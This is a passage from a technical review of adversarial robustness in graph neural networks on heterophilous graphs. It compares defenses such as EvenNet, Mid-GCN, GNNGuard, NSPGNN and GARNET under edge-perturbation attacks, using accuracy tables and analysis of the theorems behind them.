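| Separation | GPR-GNN | 48.3 (81.8) | 35.3 (70.7) | 59.9 (62.4) | 21.1 (26.1) |
| Separation | FAGCN | 60.1 (81.6) | 53.2 (74.0) | 56.0 (59.6) | 24.0 (27.2) |
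| Both | H2GCN-SVD | 67.9 (76.9) | 70.4 (73.4) | 56.7 (56.8) | 25.6 (27.6) |
| Both | GraphSAGE-SVD | 68.9 (77.5) | 69.1 (72.2) | 55.8 (57.4) | 26.6 (26.7) |
| Both | H2GCN-SMGDC | 66.5 (80.6) | 69.0 (74.3) | 54.6 (56.5) | 24.4 (27.5) |
| Both | GraphSAGE-SMGDC | 67.0 (79.4) | 68.7 (74.3) | 55.4 (55.2) | 25.2 (26.4) |

These results favor GNNs more. CPGNN beat the MLP by ten points on Cora and five on FB100. But GNNGuard was within a point of CPGNN on every graph except Snap Patents, so pruning worked about as well as separation against this attack. The Snap Patents results are weak evidence either way, because every model was close to the 20% expected by chance.

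On Citeseer, GPR-GNN was 14 points worse than an undefended GCN. APPNP fell to the GCN's level, although each of its steps gave only about a tenth of the weight to the rest of the graph. When APPNP trained on the clean graph and then classified nodes on the attacked one, it reached 69.5% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack. The damage must therefore have come from training on altered edges, which Theorem 3 doesn't cover. Changing edges after training lowered most models' accuracy by less than two points, so Metattack was a weak test in the evasion setting.

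### How much of the gain is reduced use of the graph

A model that relies less on edges is harder to attack through them, but it also benefits less from genuine edges. Clean accuracy roughly measures this tradeoff. On all of Cora's test nodes, the GCN scored 18.6 points higher than the MLP. The third column below shows the share of that lead each model kept.

| Model | Clean accuracy on Cora | Share of the GCN's lead kept | Accuracy under Nettack |
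|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.1% | 100% | 18.3% |
| H2GCN | 83.9% | 104% | 38.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 95% | 36.7% |
| CPGNN | 80.7% | 87% | 47.2% |
| GNNGuard | 80.2% | 84% | 58.3% |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.5% | 70% | 71.7% |
| GCN-SVD | 76.6% | 65% | 53.3% |
| APPNP | 72.9% | 45% | 58.3% |
| MLP | 64.6% | 0% | 64.4% |

H2GCN and GraphSAGE gained about 20 points of accuracy under attack and lost almost none on the clean graph. Judging by clean accuracy, reduced use of the graph doesn't explain their gain, but it does explain much of APPNP's. On the clean graph, APPNP lost more than half of the GCN's lead over the MLP, and it still scored below the MLP under attack. A defender could have gotten more robustness by discarding the graph, or the same robustness and better clean accuracy by using GNNGuard.

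The high α is a likely cause. Klicpera and colleagues found APPNP slightly more accurate than a GCN on Cora-ML, 85.1% against 83.4%. With α at 0.9, it was ten points less accurate than a GCN on Cora. In the Nettack comparison by Zhu and colleagues (2022), APPNP was 40 points more accurate than the GCN on Cora, but the MLP's lead over the GCN was larger, at 46 points.

GraphSAGE-SVD is the strongest evidence for separation. It kept 70% of the lead and still beat the MLP under attack. GCN-SVD kept a similar share but was 18 points less accurate under attack, which suggests that separation did more than reduce the model's dependence on edges.

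That 18-point difference depends on the version of GCN-SVD. The main comparison uses a version that adds each node's link to itself before filtering. Another common version adds it afterwards, which gives the node's own features more weight. On Citeseer, with five patterns kept, the average weight of a node's link to itself was 22 times that of other entries in the matrix in the second version and nine times in the first. With 50 patterns on Cora, the second version reached 61.7% under Nettack and 78.0% on clean data, narrowing the difference to ten points. The second version was usually more robust on the citation networks, which supports the idea that a node's own features protect a model but also means that the main comparison tested separation against the weaker version.

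On FB100, reduced use of the graph explains nearly all of GraphSAGE-SVD's robustness. GNNGuard's clean accuracy of 65.7% shows that the edges can add about nine points to the MLP's 56.6%. GraphSAGE-SVD reached 57.4%, less than one point above the MLP, so it had little accuracy to lose when the edges changed.

### Certificates

A model that survives one attack may still fail against a better one, so Zhu and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee that no attack up to a certain size can change a prediction. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the graph and, in each copy, deletes each edge with a probability of 40% and adds each missing edge with a probability of 0.1%. The smoothed model predicts the class that wins most often across the copies. If that class has a large enough majority, a few more changes can't overturn it, and the certificate gives the number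 of additions and deletions for which this holds with 99% confidence. Zhu and colleagues combine these numbers, over all correctly classified nodes, into one score. With both additions and deletions allowed, every model with separation scored higher than the GCN and GAT on all four graphs tested, by a factor of up to 11.1.

That largest factor comes from APPNP on Snap Patents, which scored 3.54 against 0.32 for the GCN, but both models classified only about a quarter of nodes correctly. Ignoring edges can improve a model's certificate score, just as it can improve its misclassification rate. The scores also don't predict performance under attack very well. On Cora, GPR-GNN scored 4.42 and CPGNN 1.87, although CPGNN was more than twice as accurate under Nettack. Zhu and colleagues point out that the certificates cover far smaller changes than their attacks made. On Cora, APPNP was the only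 model whose average certificate covered even one added edge. For deletions alone, the GCN scored about the same as H2GCN (5.39 against 5.44).

### Attacks computed on a different model

Both attacks used a GCN as their surrogate and were not adaptive. This favors any model that processes the graph differently from a GCN, because changes that mislead the surrogate may not mislead that model. An adaptive attacker could compute the attack on GraphSAGE or H2GCN itself and look for nodes whose own features are weak evidence of their class. In a poisoning attack, the attacker could also try to make the model learn to rely more on neighbors.

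Separation may also make attacks on features easier. In the example with four neighbors, raising the weight on the node's own feature from 1/5 to 1/2 makes any change to that feature count two and a half times as much. Zhu and colleagues kept all features unchanged, so their results don't measure this effect.

More recent tests give mixed support. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GraphSAGE was the most resilient undefended model on the smaller citation networks, but on the much larger OGB-arXiv, the result depended on the attack. With five changes after training, PR-BCD, which uses a GCN as its surrogate, misled GraphSAGE on 28.0% of targets and the GCN on 39.3%. SGA, which isn't designed for GraphSAGE either, reversed the order, misleading GraphSAGE on 71.3% of targets and the GCN on 58.7%.

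*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) also found that GraphSAGE loses accuracy fairly gradually as edges change, and suggests that its random sampling of neighbors may be the reason. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues switched it off and GraphSAGE still did better than a GCN under Nettack. The 2025 study made changes at random or aimed them at central nodes, so it tests resistance to damage more than to a deliberate attack on the model.

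*Less is More* (2025) comes closer to an adaptive test. Its model combines an MLP trained on the features with a GCN trained on the graph, and training encourages the two to agree. The tests include white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model. They also cover three heterophilous graphs, Actor, Wisconsin and Texas. The paper credits the features-only part with keeping the model stable when edges change. But its comparison includes neither a features-only baseline nor any of the four models described here, so it doesn't show whether the model still gains from the graph under attack.

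*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (October 2026) presents a new attack on node features and tests it on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three small heterophilous graphs. All the experiments attack a two-layer GCN, and the paper leaves tests on H2GCN and GPR-GNN to future work.

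## Graph filters that work under both homophily and heterophily

Separating a node's own features from its neighbors' features doesn't determine how a model should use the neighbors. A model that has learned that neighbors usually share a class, or that they usually differ, will misclassify nodes when an attack changes that pattern. EvenNet and Mid-GCN address this problem without comparing nodes or deleting edges. They use graph filters, which control how much each node draws on nodes one, two or more steps away.

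### Filters and frequencies

The normalized adjacency matrix Â has an entry of 1/√(d(u)d(v)) for each pair of linked nodes u and v, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the features X by Â gives each node a weighted sum over its neighbors. Multiplying by Â again gives a sum over every node it can reach in two steps, including itself. A graph filter adds up these results with chosen weights:

Z = w₀X + w₁ÂX + w₂Â²X + … + w_K Â^K X

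Any set of values on the nodes is a sum of fixed patterns, each with a frequency λ between 0 and 2. In a low-frequency pattern, linked nodes have similar values, and in a high-frequency pattern they tend to have opposite ones. The filter multiplies each pattern by

g(λ) = w₀ + w₁(1 − λ) + w₂(1 − λ)² + …

A low-pass filter such as I + Â, where I is the identity matrix, adds the neighbors' features to the node's own, which smooths out differences between them. A high-pass filter such as I − Â subtracts the neighbors' features, which sharpens the differences. In the small dating network from earlier sections, the low-pass filter gives 0 for everyone, which erases the distinction between men and women. The high-pass filter preserves the distinction by performing the same subtraction that GraphSAGE can learn. A GCN is roughly a low-pass filter. NSPGNN, the defense by Zhu, Ai and colleagues, uses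 both types.

*Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced GPR-GNN, which learns the weights instead of fixing them. An MLP first processes each node's features, and the filter then combines the results. Training can make w₁ positive on a homophilous graph and negative on a heterophilous one. This flexibility doesn't guarantee robustness, since GPR-GNN nearly collapsed under Nettack on FB100.

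### Why EvenNet ignores direct neighbors

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, restrict GPR-GNN's filter to even powers:

Z = (w₀I + w₂Â² + w₄Â⁴ + …) · MLP(X)

EvenNet uses only walks of even length. The idea comes from the saying about social networks that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and so is the friend of my friend. EvenNet also leaves out links from nodes to themselves, because with them a two-step walk could stay in place for one step and move to a direct neighbor on the other.

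With two classes, a two-step neighbor shares a node's label if both steps stay within a class or both cross between classes. If every step stays within a class with probability h, the probability of a shared label is

h² + (1 − h)²

This is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 at h = 0.9, and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 at h = 0.1. Two-step neighbors are therefore equally informative on both graphs, so a model can treat them the same way on each.

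This symmetry breaks down with more classes. With five, the probability is still 0.81 at h = 0.9 but, as the discussion of H2GCN showed, close to chance at h = 0.1. For k classes of equal size, with edges spread evenly over the other classes, Lei and colleagues prove that a node's own class is never less common than any other class two steps away. The difference between the two shares is

(h − (1 − h)/(k − 1))²

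The expression inside the brackets is the same difference for direct neighbors. With five classes and h = 0.1, it is −0.125, and its square is 0.016. EvenNet therefore discards a weak signal from direct neighbors and keeps one eight times weaker. Even at h = 0, only a quarter of two-step neighbors would share the node's label.

The loss is smaller if edges follow a pattern. In the earlier ring of five classes, where each node links only to the two classes beside its own, half of a node's two-step neighbors share its label.

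### A change of homophily between training and testing

Lei and colleagues' Theorem 3 compares an even filter with one that uses all powers, when each is trained on a homophilous graph and tested on a heterophilous one, or the reverse. It states that the even filter has the smaller difference in error between the two graphs. This is because reversing homophily moves the label pattern from one end of the frequency range to the other, and an even filter, for which g(λ) = g(2 − λ), scales a low frequency and the matching high frequency equally. The theorem covers two classes and assumes that the highest frequency is exactly 2. That holds only if some connected component of the graph splits into two groups with every edge running between them, so a single triangle in a connected graph rules it out.

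A test on synthetic two-class graphs supports the prediction:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained at h = 0.92, tested at 0.92 | Trained at 0.92, tested at 0.08 | Trained at 0.08, tested at 0.08 | Trained at 0.08, tested at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.9 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
| GPR-GNN | 95.9 | 53.5 | 96.0 | 66.5 |
| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

GPR-GNN performed slightly better than EvenNet when the test graph resembled the training graph, but worse than the MLP when it was trained on a homophilous graph and tested on a heterophilous one. EvenNet's performance hardly changed between the two settings.

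### EvenNet under attack

Lei and colleagues ran two poisoning attacks, Metattack and MinMax, with a budget of 20% of the edges and a GCN as the surrogate. On the homophilous graphs, they used 10% of the nodes for training. ACM is a network of papers with three classes.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | ACM, Metattack | Chameleon, MinMax | Squirrel, MinMax |
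|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.6 | 62.9 | 85.7 | 48.8 | 30.3 |
| GCN | 63.8 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 31.2 |
| GNNGuard (faster version on the last two) | 76.0 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| GPR-GNN | 76.3 | 69.6 | 88.8 | 50.4 | 32.5 |
| EvenNet | 77.7 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 52.9 | 33.2 |

EvenNet beat the MLP on every graph, which many defenses fail to do. But it led GPR-GNN by only 1 to 2.5 points, so removing the odd powers explains little of its robustness.

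The attack on Cora also seems to have been weak. Zhu and colleagues (2022) reported 32.0% for a GCN and 48.3% for GPR-GNN under Metattack with the same nominal budget, compared with 63.8% and 76.3% here.

On the heterophilous graphs, the attack cut EvenNet's lead over the MLP from 19 points to 4 on Chameleon and from 17 to 3 on Squirrel, so EvenNet lost most of what it had gained from the edges. Lei and colleagues say they did not focus on such graphs because GNNs already perform badly on them, but their clean results show that EvenNet made good use of the edges before the attack. The duplicate nodes in both datasets are a particular concern because the models in these tests were trained on 60% of the nodes.

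EvenNet's clearest advantage came in an evasion test with DICE, which randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. When the number of changed edges was 120% of the number in the original ACM graph, EvenNet scored 88.7% and GPR-GNN 63.4%. This test closely matches the theorem because DICE shifts homophily across the whole test graph. EvenNet had no advantage when Lei and colleagues added and deleted edges without regard to class, which creates no homophily gap between training and test nodes. On Cora with a 60% budget, it scored 76.0% and GPR-GNN 76.7%.

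### Mid-GCN's middle frequencies

Huang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks*, argue for keeping the middle frequencies. Their basic filter is

(I − Â)(I + Â) = I − Â², with g(λ) = λ(2 − λ)

It has a strength of 1 at λ = 1 and 0 at both ends of the spectrum. Since it contains only even powers, EvenNet could learn it too, by setting w₀ to 1 and w₂ to −1.

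The argument for robustness starts from the observation that Metattack changed the middle eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer less than the others. In Theorem 2, Huang and colleagues state that adding or removing one edge changes middle-frequency eigenvalues least in expectation. But the proof averages over the graph's existing edges, and an attacker doesn't pick edges at random. The proof also covers only the eigenvalues, although an attack changes the eigenvectors too.

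According to a second theorem, the middle-frequency filter leaves the distance between two linked nodes unchanged, whatever their degrees, if they have no neighbor in common. On Cora, Metattack with a 25% budget changed the average distance between linked nodes with more than ten neighbors by 2.7% for Mid-GCN and 5.4% for a GCN.

The model that Huang and colleagues tested has an adjustable setting, α:

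(αI − Â)(I + Â) = αI − (1 − α)Â − Â²

They describe α near 0 as a high-pass filter and take good results for α between 0 and 0.7 as evidence that middle and high frequencies matter. But the filter at α = 0, −(Â + Â²), is low-pass. Its strength is 2 at the lowest frequency and 0 at the highest, and the minus sign makes no difference because a learned matrix follows. At α = 0.5, the value used for Cora, the strength is 1 at the lowest frequency and at most 0.56 in the middle. The experiments therefore don't isolate the benefit of middle frequencies.

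The results themselves are good. Metattack had a budget of 25% and used its default settings:

| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Actor, clean | Actor, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5 | 47.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.4 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 30.1 | 27.0 |
| Mid-GCN | 84.6 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

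Mid-GCN also reached 64.7% on Polblogs, compared with 45.2% for the GCN. Polblogs is a network of blogs without node features, so reliance on a node's own features can't explain that result. It may well explain the result on Actor, the only heterophilous graph tested. An MLP reached 35.0% on Actor in the experiment by Wang, Guo and colleagues, and the filter for Actor used α = 2, which gives a node's own features twice the weight of the one-step and two-step terms.

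### A shift in homophily and a single false edge

A filter can be insensitive to a change in homophily without being resistant to an optimized attack. Reversing homophily changes every edge, so the two changes along a two-step path cancel, but a false edge changes only one step and its effect remains.

Suppose a node with a feature of +1 has four neighbors, and all nearby nodes belong to its class. An attacker links it to a node with a feature of −1 that has four neighbors of its own class. The table uses plain averages in place of Â, and its last column gives the results when every edge joins different classes instead.

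| Filter | All edges within classes | One false edge added | All edges between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass, I + Â | 2 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Even powers, I + Â² | 2 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Middle frequencies, I − Â² | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Mid-GCN with α = 0.5 | −1 | −0.48 | 0 |

The reversal does not affect the even filter, but one false edge reduces its signal by 16%, almost as much as the 20% that the low-pass filter loses. EvenNet leaves out the false neighbor's value but still includes the values of that neighbor's neighbors.

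The pure middle-frequency filter gives the same result on homophilous and heterophilous graphs only because it erases the label pattern in both. Huang and colleagues prove that its error is equal on a fully homophilous ring and a fully heterophilous one, but that error is the same as for an output unrelated to the labels. With α = 0.5, one false edge removes about half of the signal. The example has no noise or training, so it can't be used to predict Mid-GCN's accuracy, but it shows that treating homophily and heterophily equally gives no protection by itself.

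### Adaptive attacks

Neither paper computes an attack on its own model. Lei and colleagues did test EvenNet against injection attacks with HAO, and it kept 75% to 77% accuracy on Cora. But HAO evades similarity checks, which EvenNet doesn't use.

An attacker who knew about EvenNet would choose which nodes to link to a target based on the classes of those nodes' neighbors. On a two-class graph where nearly all edges join different classes, the most harmful false edge would connect the target to a node of its own class, like an edge between two men in the dating network. A pruning defense would tend to keep such an edge.

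The argument for Mid-GCN depends on which frequencies attacks disturb, and an attacker can change that. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for a GCN with SVD filtering, which keeps the large singular values. These attacks disturbed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an ordinary GCN did. Middle frequencies may have been stable under Metattack only because disturbing them would not have helped it attack its surrogate model.

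*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence. It tests GPR-GNN against evasion attacks that use full knowledge of the model and target nodes not seen during training. With a budget of 25% of the targets' edges, the PR-BCD attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Squirrel from 42% to 7% and GPR-GNN's from 40% to 15%. GPR-GNN's learned filter was therefore more robust than the GCN, but it still lost more than half of its accuracy. Adversarial training raised GPR-GNN's accuracy under attack to 29%, although with a standard error of nine points.

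Gosch and colleagues also found that the filter can learn to ignore the graph. On a small social network, GPR-GNN made almost no use of the edges after training against an attacker with no limit on changes per node. It kept using the edges when they limited the changes at each node. Their main results don't include an MLP for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much GPR-GNN still gained from Squirrel's edges under attack.

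### Spectral defenses from 2025 and 2026

*Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines low-, middle- and high-frequency filters with the unfiltered features and lets each node weight them differently. On clean Squirrel data, the model reached 52.3% accuracy and EvenNet reached 49.7%. The main attack test used DICE on WikiCS, a homophilous network of Wikipedia articles. Changing 10% of the edges lowered the model's accuracy from 85.5% to 77.6% and a GCN's from 82.0% to 60.6%. DICE is not an optimized attack, and the test doesn't show how the model performs on an attacked heterophilous graph.

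Mid-GCN's basic filter, I − Â², has no one-step term, so a false neighbor has no direct influence through it. The Mid-GCN paper nonetheless offers a proof that the filter cancels this influence if the false neighbor resembles its own neighbors. Under the proof's assumptions, the two-step term brings in the false neighbor's features as strongly as a one-step term would, but with a minus sign.

In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate extra labeled nodes and edges instead of filtering the graph. They penalize weak patterns in the generator's internal representation because they found label information concentrated in the strong ones. They report tests on heterophilous graphs and under adaptive attacks, and describe the gains over a strong existing defense as modest but consistent. *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (2025)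 combines a filter with ordinary message passing and computes a robustness certificate from the trained model. The certificate also covers adaptive attacks that stay within its limits.

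## Judging edges by neighborhoods or structural roles

Graph filters avoid judging individual edges. A defender who still wants to find the false edges can question premise 3, that node features show which nodes are similar. Pruning may fail on heterophilous graphs only because it compares the nodes' own features. The main alternatives are to compare the nodes' structural roles or their neighbors' features.

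### GNNGuard with structural roles

The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Zhang and Zitnik's paper raised the problem before publication. One objected that favoring similar neighbors limits GNNGuard to tasks where homophily dominates, and another called the homophily assumption a major concern. A third thought the assumption reasonable in practice and noted that the paper stated it clearly.

Zhang and Zitnik responded with a version of GNNGuard that compares nodes' graphlet counts. A graphlet is a small pattern of linked nodes, such as a triangle or a star, and a node's counts record how often it appears in each position of each pattern. Nodes with similar counts have similar structural roles, whatever their features. They tested this version on a synthetic graph with 1,000 nodes and 1,600 edges, built from cycles with house-shaped patterns attached, in which each node's label was its role. Under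 Nettack, GNNGuard reached 77.5% accuracy, while the same GNN without a defense reached 45%. GNNGuard beat the best other defense by 19.2%, so that defense reached 58.3% if the figure means percentage points, or 65.0% if it means a relative gain.

In their published paper, Zhang and Zitnik describe GNNGuard as the first technique to defend heterophilous graphs successfully. One reviewer objected that role similarity is "still some sort of assumption on the graph". The meta-review repeated this point but added that some reviewers did not see it as a reason for rejection. The test also favored GNNGuard, because the labels were defined by the same property that the defense compared.

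The small dating network from earlier sections illustrates the new assumption. Each of the three men is linked to all three women, so all six people have the same structural role and every genuine edge gets a perfect score. A defense that compares features could delete all of these edges. But suppose an attacker links two of the men. Both now have four links and form triangles with the women, so their graphlet counts match each other's and nobody else's, and the false edge becomes the only edge in the graph with a perfect score.

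In other networks, genuine edges join nodes with different structural roles. For example, a fraudster with hundreds of victims is a hub, while most of the victims have few links, so a defense that compares roles would give the genuine edges between them low scores.

In *GARNET*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the graphlet version on Chameleon and Squirrel, with GPR-GNN as the underlying model. Nettack changed five edges per target, and Metattack changed 20% of all edges. The last two columns are for GARNET, their own defense, explained later in this section.

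| Accuracy (%) | No defense, clean | No defense, attacked | GNNGuard, clean | GNNGuard, attacked | GARNET, clean | GARNET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Nettack | 71.5 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 62.2 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 61.4 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 49.9 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Squirrel, Nettack | 41.4 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 43.6 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 39.5 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

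GNNGuard did worse than no defense in every row. It was already two to seven points behind on the clean graphs, and the attacks barely widened the gap in one case and narrowed it in the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that the attacks distorted the graphlet counts, but that can't be the main reason for a gap that existed before the attacks. More likely, role similarity doesn't identify the useful neighbors on these graphs.

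### Comparing the neighbors' features

Zhu, Ai and colleagues, whose 2024 paper found that homophily can rise on attacked Squirrel, compare neighborhoods instead. Their measure is

s(u, v) = cos( (AᵗX)(u), (AᵗX)(v) ), with t = 1 or 2

where A is the adjacency matrix and X holds the features. With t = 1, the measure compares the sum of the features of u's neighbors with the same sum for v. With t = 2, it compares sums over nodes two steps away.

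Comparing nodes' own features had failed to separate attack edges from genuine ones on attacked Chameleon, but this measure was clearly lower for the attack edges. It also separated the two groups on three homophilous graphs. This is good evidence that a better measure can detect attack edges that GCN-Jaccard would miss, at least when the attacker isn't trying to evade it.

The measure doesn't work on every heterophilous graph. In the dating network, let each man have the features (1, 0) and each woman (0, 1). A man's neighbors are all women, so his sum is (0, 3), while a woman's is (3, 0), and the similarity across every genuine edge is 0. If an attacker links two men, each of their sums becomes (1, 3) and the false edge scores 1, while no genuine edge scores above 0.32. Deleting the lowest-scoring edges would remove the genuine edges before the false one.

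The ring of five classes, where each node links only to the two classes beside its own, has the same problem. If nodes in different classes share no features, linked nodes have neighborhoods with nothing in common, so their similarity is 0. Nodes two places apart on the ring never link, but they share one neighboring class and have a similarity of 0.5. Pruning by this measure replaces the assumption that linked nodes have similar features with the assumption that they have similar neighborhoods.

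### Nearest-neighbor graphs in NSPGNN

The defense that Zhu, Ai and colleagues built on this measure, NSPGNN, avoids much of the problem. They describe it as pruning malicious edges, but it builds new graphs instead of deciding which existing edges to keep:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of nodes, linked or not, once with t = 1 and once with t = 2.
2. For each value of t, link every node to the k₁ nodes most similar to it. This gives two nearest-neighbor graphs.
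3. Link every node to the k₂ nodes least similar to it, which gives two farthest-neighbor graphs.
4. Train a GNN on these four graphs. Each layer smooths a node's numbers toward those of its nearest neighbors (a low-pass filter), sharpens the difference from its farthest neighbors (a high-pass filter), and processes the node's own numbers separately.

In the dating network, the nearest-neighbor graphs would link men to men and women to women, because people of the same sex have identical neighborhoods. NSPGNN therefore turns a heterophilous graph into a homophilous one. This works if nodes in the same class have similar neighborhoods and those neighborhoods differ between classes, which is the condition Ma, Liu and colleagues gave for a GCN to do well. NSPGNN is unlikely to help much on a graph like Actor, where a neighbor's label gives almost no information about a node's own.

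The table gives results under Minmax, which changed 25% of the edges before training. Crocodile is a third Wikipedia network, with 11,631 pages, five classes and an h of 0.23.

| Accuracy (%) | Chameleon, clean | Chameleon, attacked | Squirrel, clean | Squirrel, attacked | Crocodile, clean | Crocodile, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GNN | 71.01 | 38.38 | 51.30 | 30.51 | 63.18 | 45.99 |
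| H2GCN | 61.73 | 41.38 | 34.39 | 28.87 | 54.71 | 42.71 |
| GARNET | 67.74 | 47.79 | 47.82 | 33.19 | 68.53 | 60.76 |
| NSPGNN | 73.84 | 53.05 | 62.21 | 41.53 | 71.96 | 59.36 |

NSPGNN was the most accurate model on attacked Chameleon and Squirrel. On Crocodile, it beat GARNET at every attack budget below 25% but trailed it by 1.4 points at 25%. The paper reports gains as relative percentages, so its 25.13% gain on Squirrel is a difference of 8.3 percentage points in accuracy. Most of the benefit comes from the nearest-neighbor graphs, since NSPGNN still reached 51.56% accuracy on Chameleon and 59.11% on Crocodile without the farthest-neighbor graphs.

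The comparison has no features-only baseline. In the experiments described earlier, features-only models scored 49% to 54% on Chameleon and 30% to 37% on Squirrel. The data splits differ, but these figures suggest that NSPGNN had lost most of its benefit from the graph on Chameleon and still had a small advantage over features-only models on Squirrel.

The duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel are an unusually serious problem for NSPGNN. Two nodes with the same neighbors have a neighbor similarity of exactly 1, so on the clean graph NSPGNN will tend to link a test node to its copy in the training set. This may account for some of its high clean accuracy.

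### What the theorem about neighbor similarity proves

Zhu, Ai and colleagues call their method universally robust. They base this claim on their Theorem 2, which relates neighbor similarity to the classification loss without using the homophily ratio. They conclude that attacks tend to link nodes whose neighborhoods are dissimilar. However, the theorem multiplies each similarity by the two nodes' prediction errors, which depend on the labels.

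A linear GNN shows why this matters. If the model takes one training step of size η, its loss changes by approximately

−η · Σ [ z(u) · z(v) ] · [ e(u) · e(v) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of training nodes. z(u) is the sum of the features of u's neighbors, so the first bracket is the unnormalized similarity between the two nodes' sums. e(u) is the list of predicted class probabilities for u minus its true label, so the second bracket is positive when the model's errors on the two nodes are in the same direction and negative when they are in opposite directions.

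Suppose an untrained model gives each of two classes a probability of 50%. For two nodes in the same class, the second bracket is 0.5. Lowering their similarity from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces their contribution to the fall in loss from 0.4η to 0.1η, so the model learns less. For two nodes in different classes, the second bracket is −0.5, so the pair increases the loss, and the same change in similarity reduces that increase from 0.4η to 0.1η. Low similarity therefore raises the loss only when the two nodes' errors align, as they do here for nodes in the same class.

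This result makes sense because a classifier benefits when nodes in the same class look alike and nodes in different classes don't. But it applies to pairs of nodes whether or not they are linked, and it doesn't imply that attack edges will join nodes with dissimilar neighborhoods. In the dating network, the false edge between two men does harm by making their neighborhoods look more like women's, even though the two men's neighborhoods remain identical to each other. The claim of universality therefore depends on the experiments, whose three heterophilous graphs are all Wikipedia networks.

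Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, bring labels into the score directly. They first group the nodes into clusters and use the clusters as stand-in labels, y. They then compute

complexity = 2 · yᵀ H⁻¹ y / N

where N is the number of nodes and H records how similar each pair of nodes is after averaging features over their neighborhoods. The complexity is low if similar nodes tend to have the same stand-in label. An edge's score is the amount by which the complexity changes when the defender removes that edge, and the defense deletes the edges with the highest scores.

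The score is the absolute size of the change, so an edge that makes the classes much easier to separate can score as high as one that makes them much harder to separate. Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error after an edge is removed, but the bound gets looser as the edge's score rises, so it doesn't justify deleting high-scoring edges. They do find that attacks increase the number of high-scoring edges. They tested on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs, Pubmed and Flickr, but not on any of the heterophilous graphs discussed here.

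### GARNET's reconstruction

GARNET also replaces the given graph, but without comparing features. It uses the patterns and frequencies introduced in the previous section:

1. Find the r patterns with the lowest frequencies in the attacked graph, where r is about 50.
2. Give each node a list of its values in those patterns, each multiplied by √|1 − λ|, where λ is the pattern's frequency.
3. Link each node to the nodes with the closest lists, perhaps 50 of them.
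4. Delete the new edges that contribute least to a statistical model of how the lists arose.
5. Train an ordinary GNN on the result.

Deng and colleagues assume, as in SVD filtering, that attacks mostly disturb weak patterns. They use the strong patterns to guess which edges the clean graph contained, rather than training on those patterns alone. They prove that if no chosen frequency exceeds 1, the squared distances between the lists of linked nodes add up to at most r/4 over the whole graph, regardless of its size. Genuine neighbors should therefore usually have close lists. Linking the nearest nodes alone made the models more accurate under attack, and the deletions in step 4 added about two more points.

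In the table above, GARNET beat the undefended model by four to seven points under attack, and the attacks lowered its accuracy by no more than 1.5 points. Its clean accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the undefended model's, so it was not simply discarding the graph. GARNET also had far lower misclassification rates than an undefended GCN on both heterophilous graphs in the 2026 benchmark. Ngo and colleagues conclude more generally that structurally flexible defenses are more resilient on heterophilous graphs.

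Deng and colleagues say that GARNET does not assume homophily. This is true of labels and features, but GARNET does make an assumption about edges. In a low-frequency pattern, linked nodes have similar values, so GARNET looks for edges between nodes in the same part of the graph. The pattern that separates men from women in the dating network has the highest possible frequency, 2, and GARNET leaves it out. All six people then have identical lists, so it has no basis for choosing which of them to link. On a larger dating network, it might recover people's towns but not whom they date. Its success on Chameleon and Squirrel suggests that much of the useful structure in those graphs is low-frequency.

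### Learning a hidden homophilous graph

A defender can also build the new graph mainly from features, which an attack on edges leaves unchanged. Qiu, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks*, do this with a method called LHS. It starts by writing each node's features as a weighted sum of other nodes' features. The weights Q minimize

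‖X − QX‖² + λ‖Q‖²

with zeros on the diagonal, so that no node can simply copy itself. If the features of each class follow their own pattern, nodes will get most of their weight from others in the same class. LHS keeps only the strongest patterns in Q, removes negative values, and treats the remaining weights as edges.

It then trains a GCN on this graph and on two randomly damaged copies of it. Training encourages a node to get similar results in both copies, and labeled nodes of the same class to get similar results to each other. LHS uses these results to build the hidden graph again, then blends in the original:

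new graph = ζ · (given graph) + (1 − ζ) · (hidden graph)

The weight ζ is smaller for more heterophilous graphs, so the given edges have less influence when they are less likely to join nodes of the same class.

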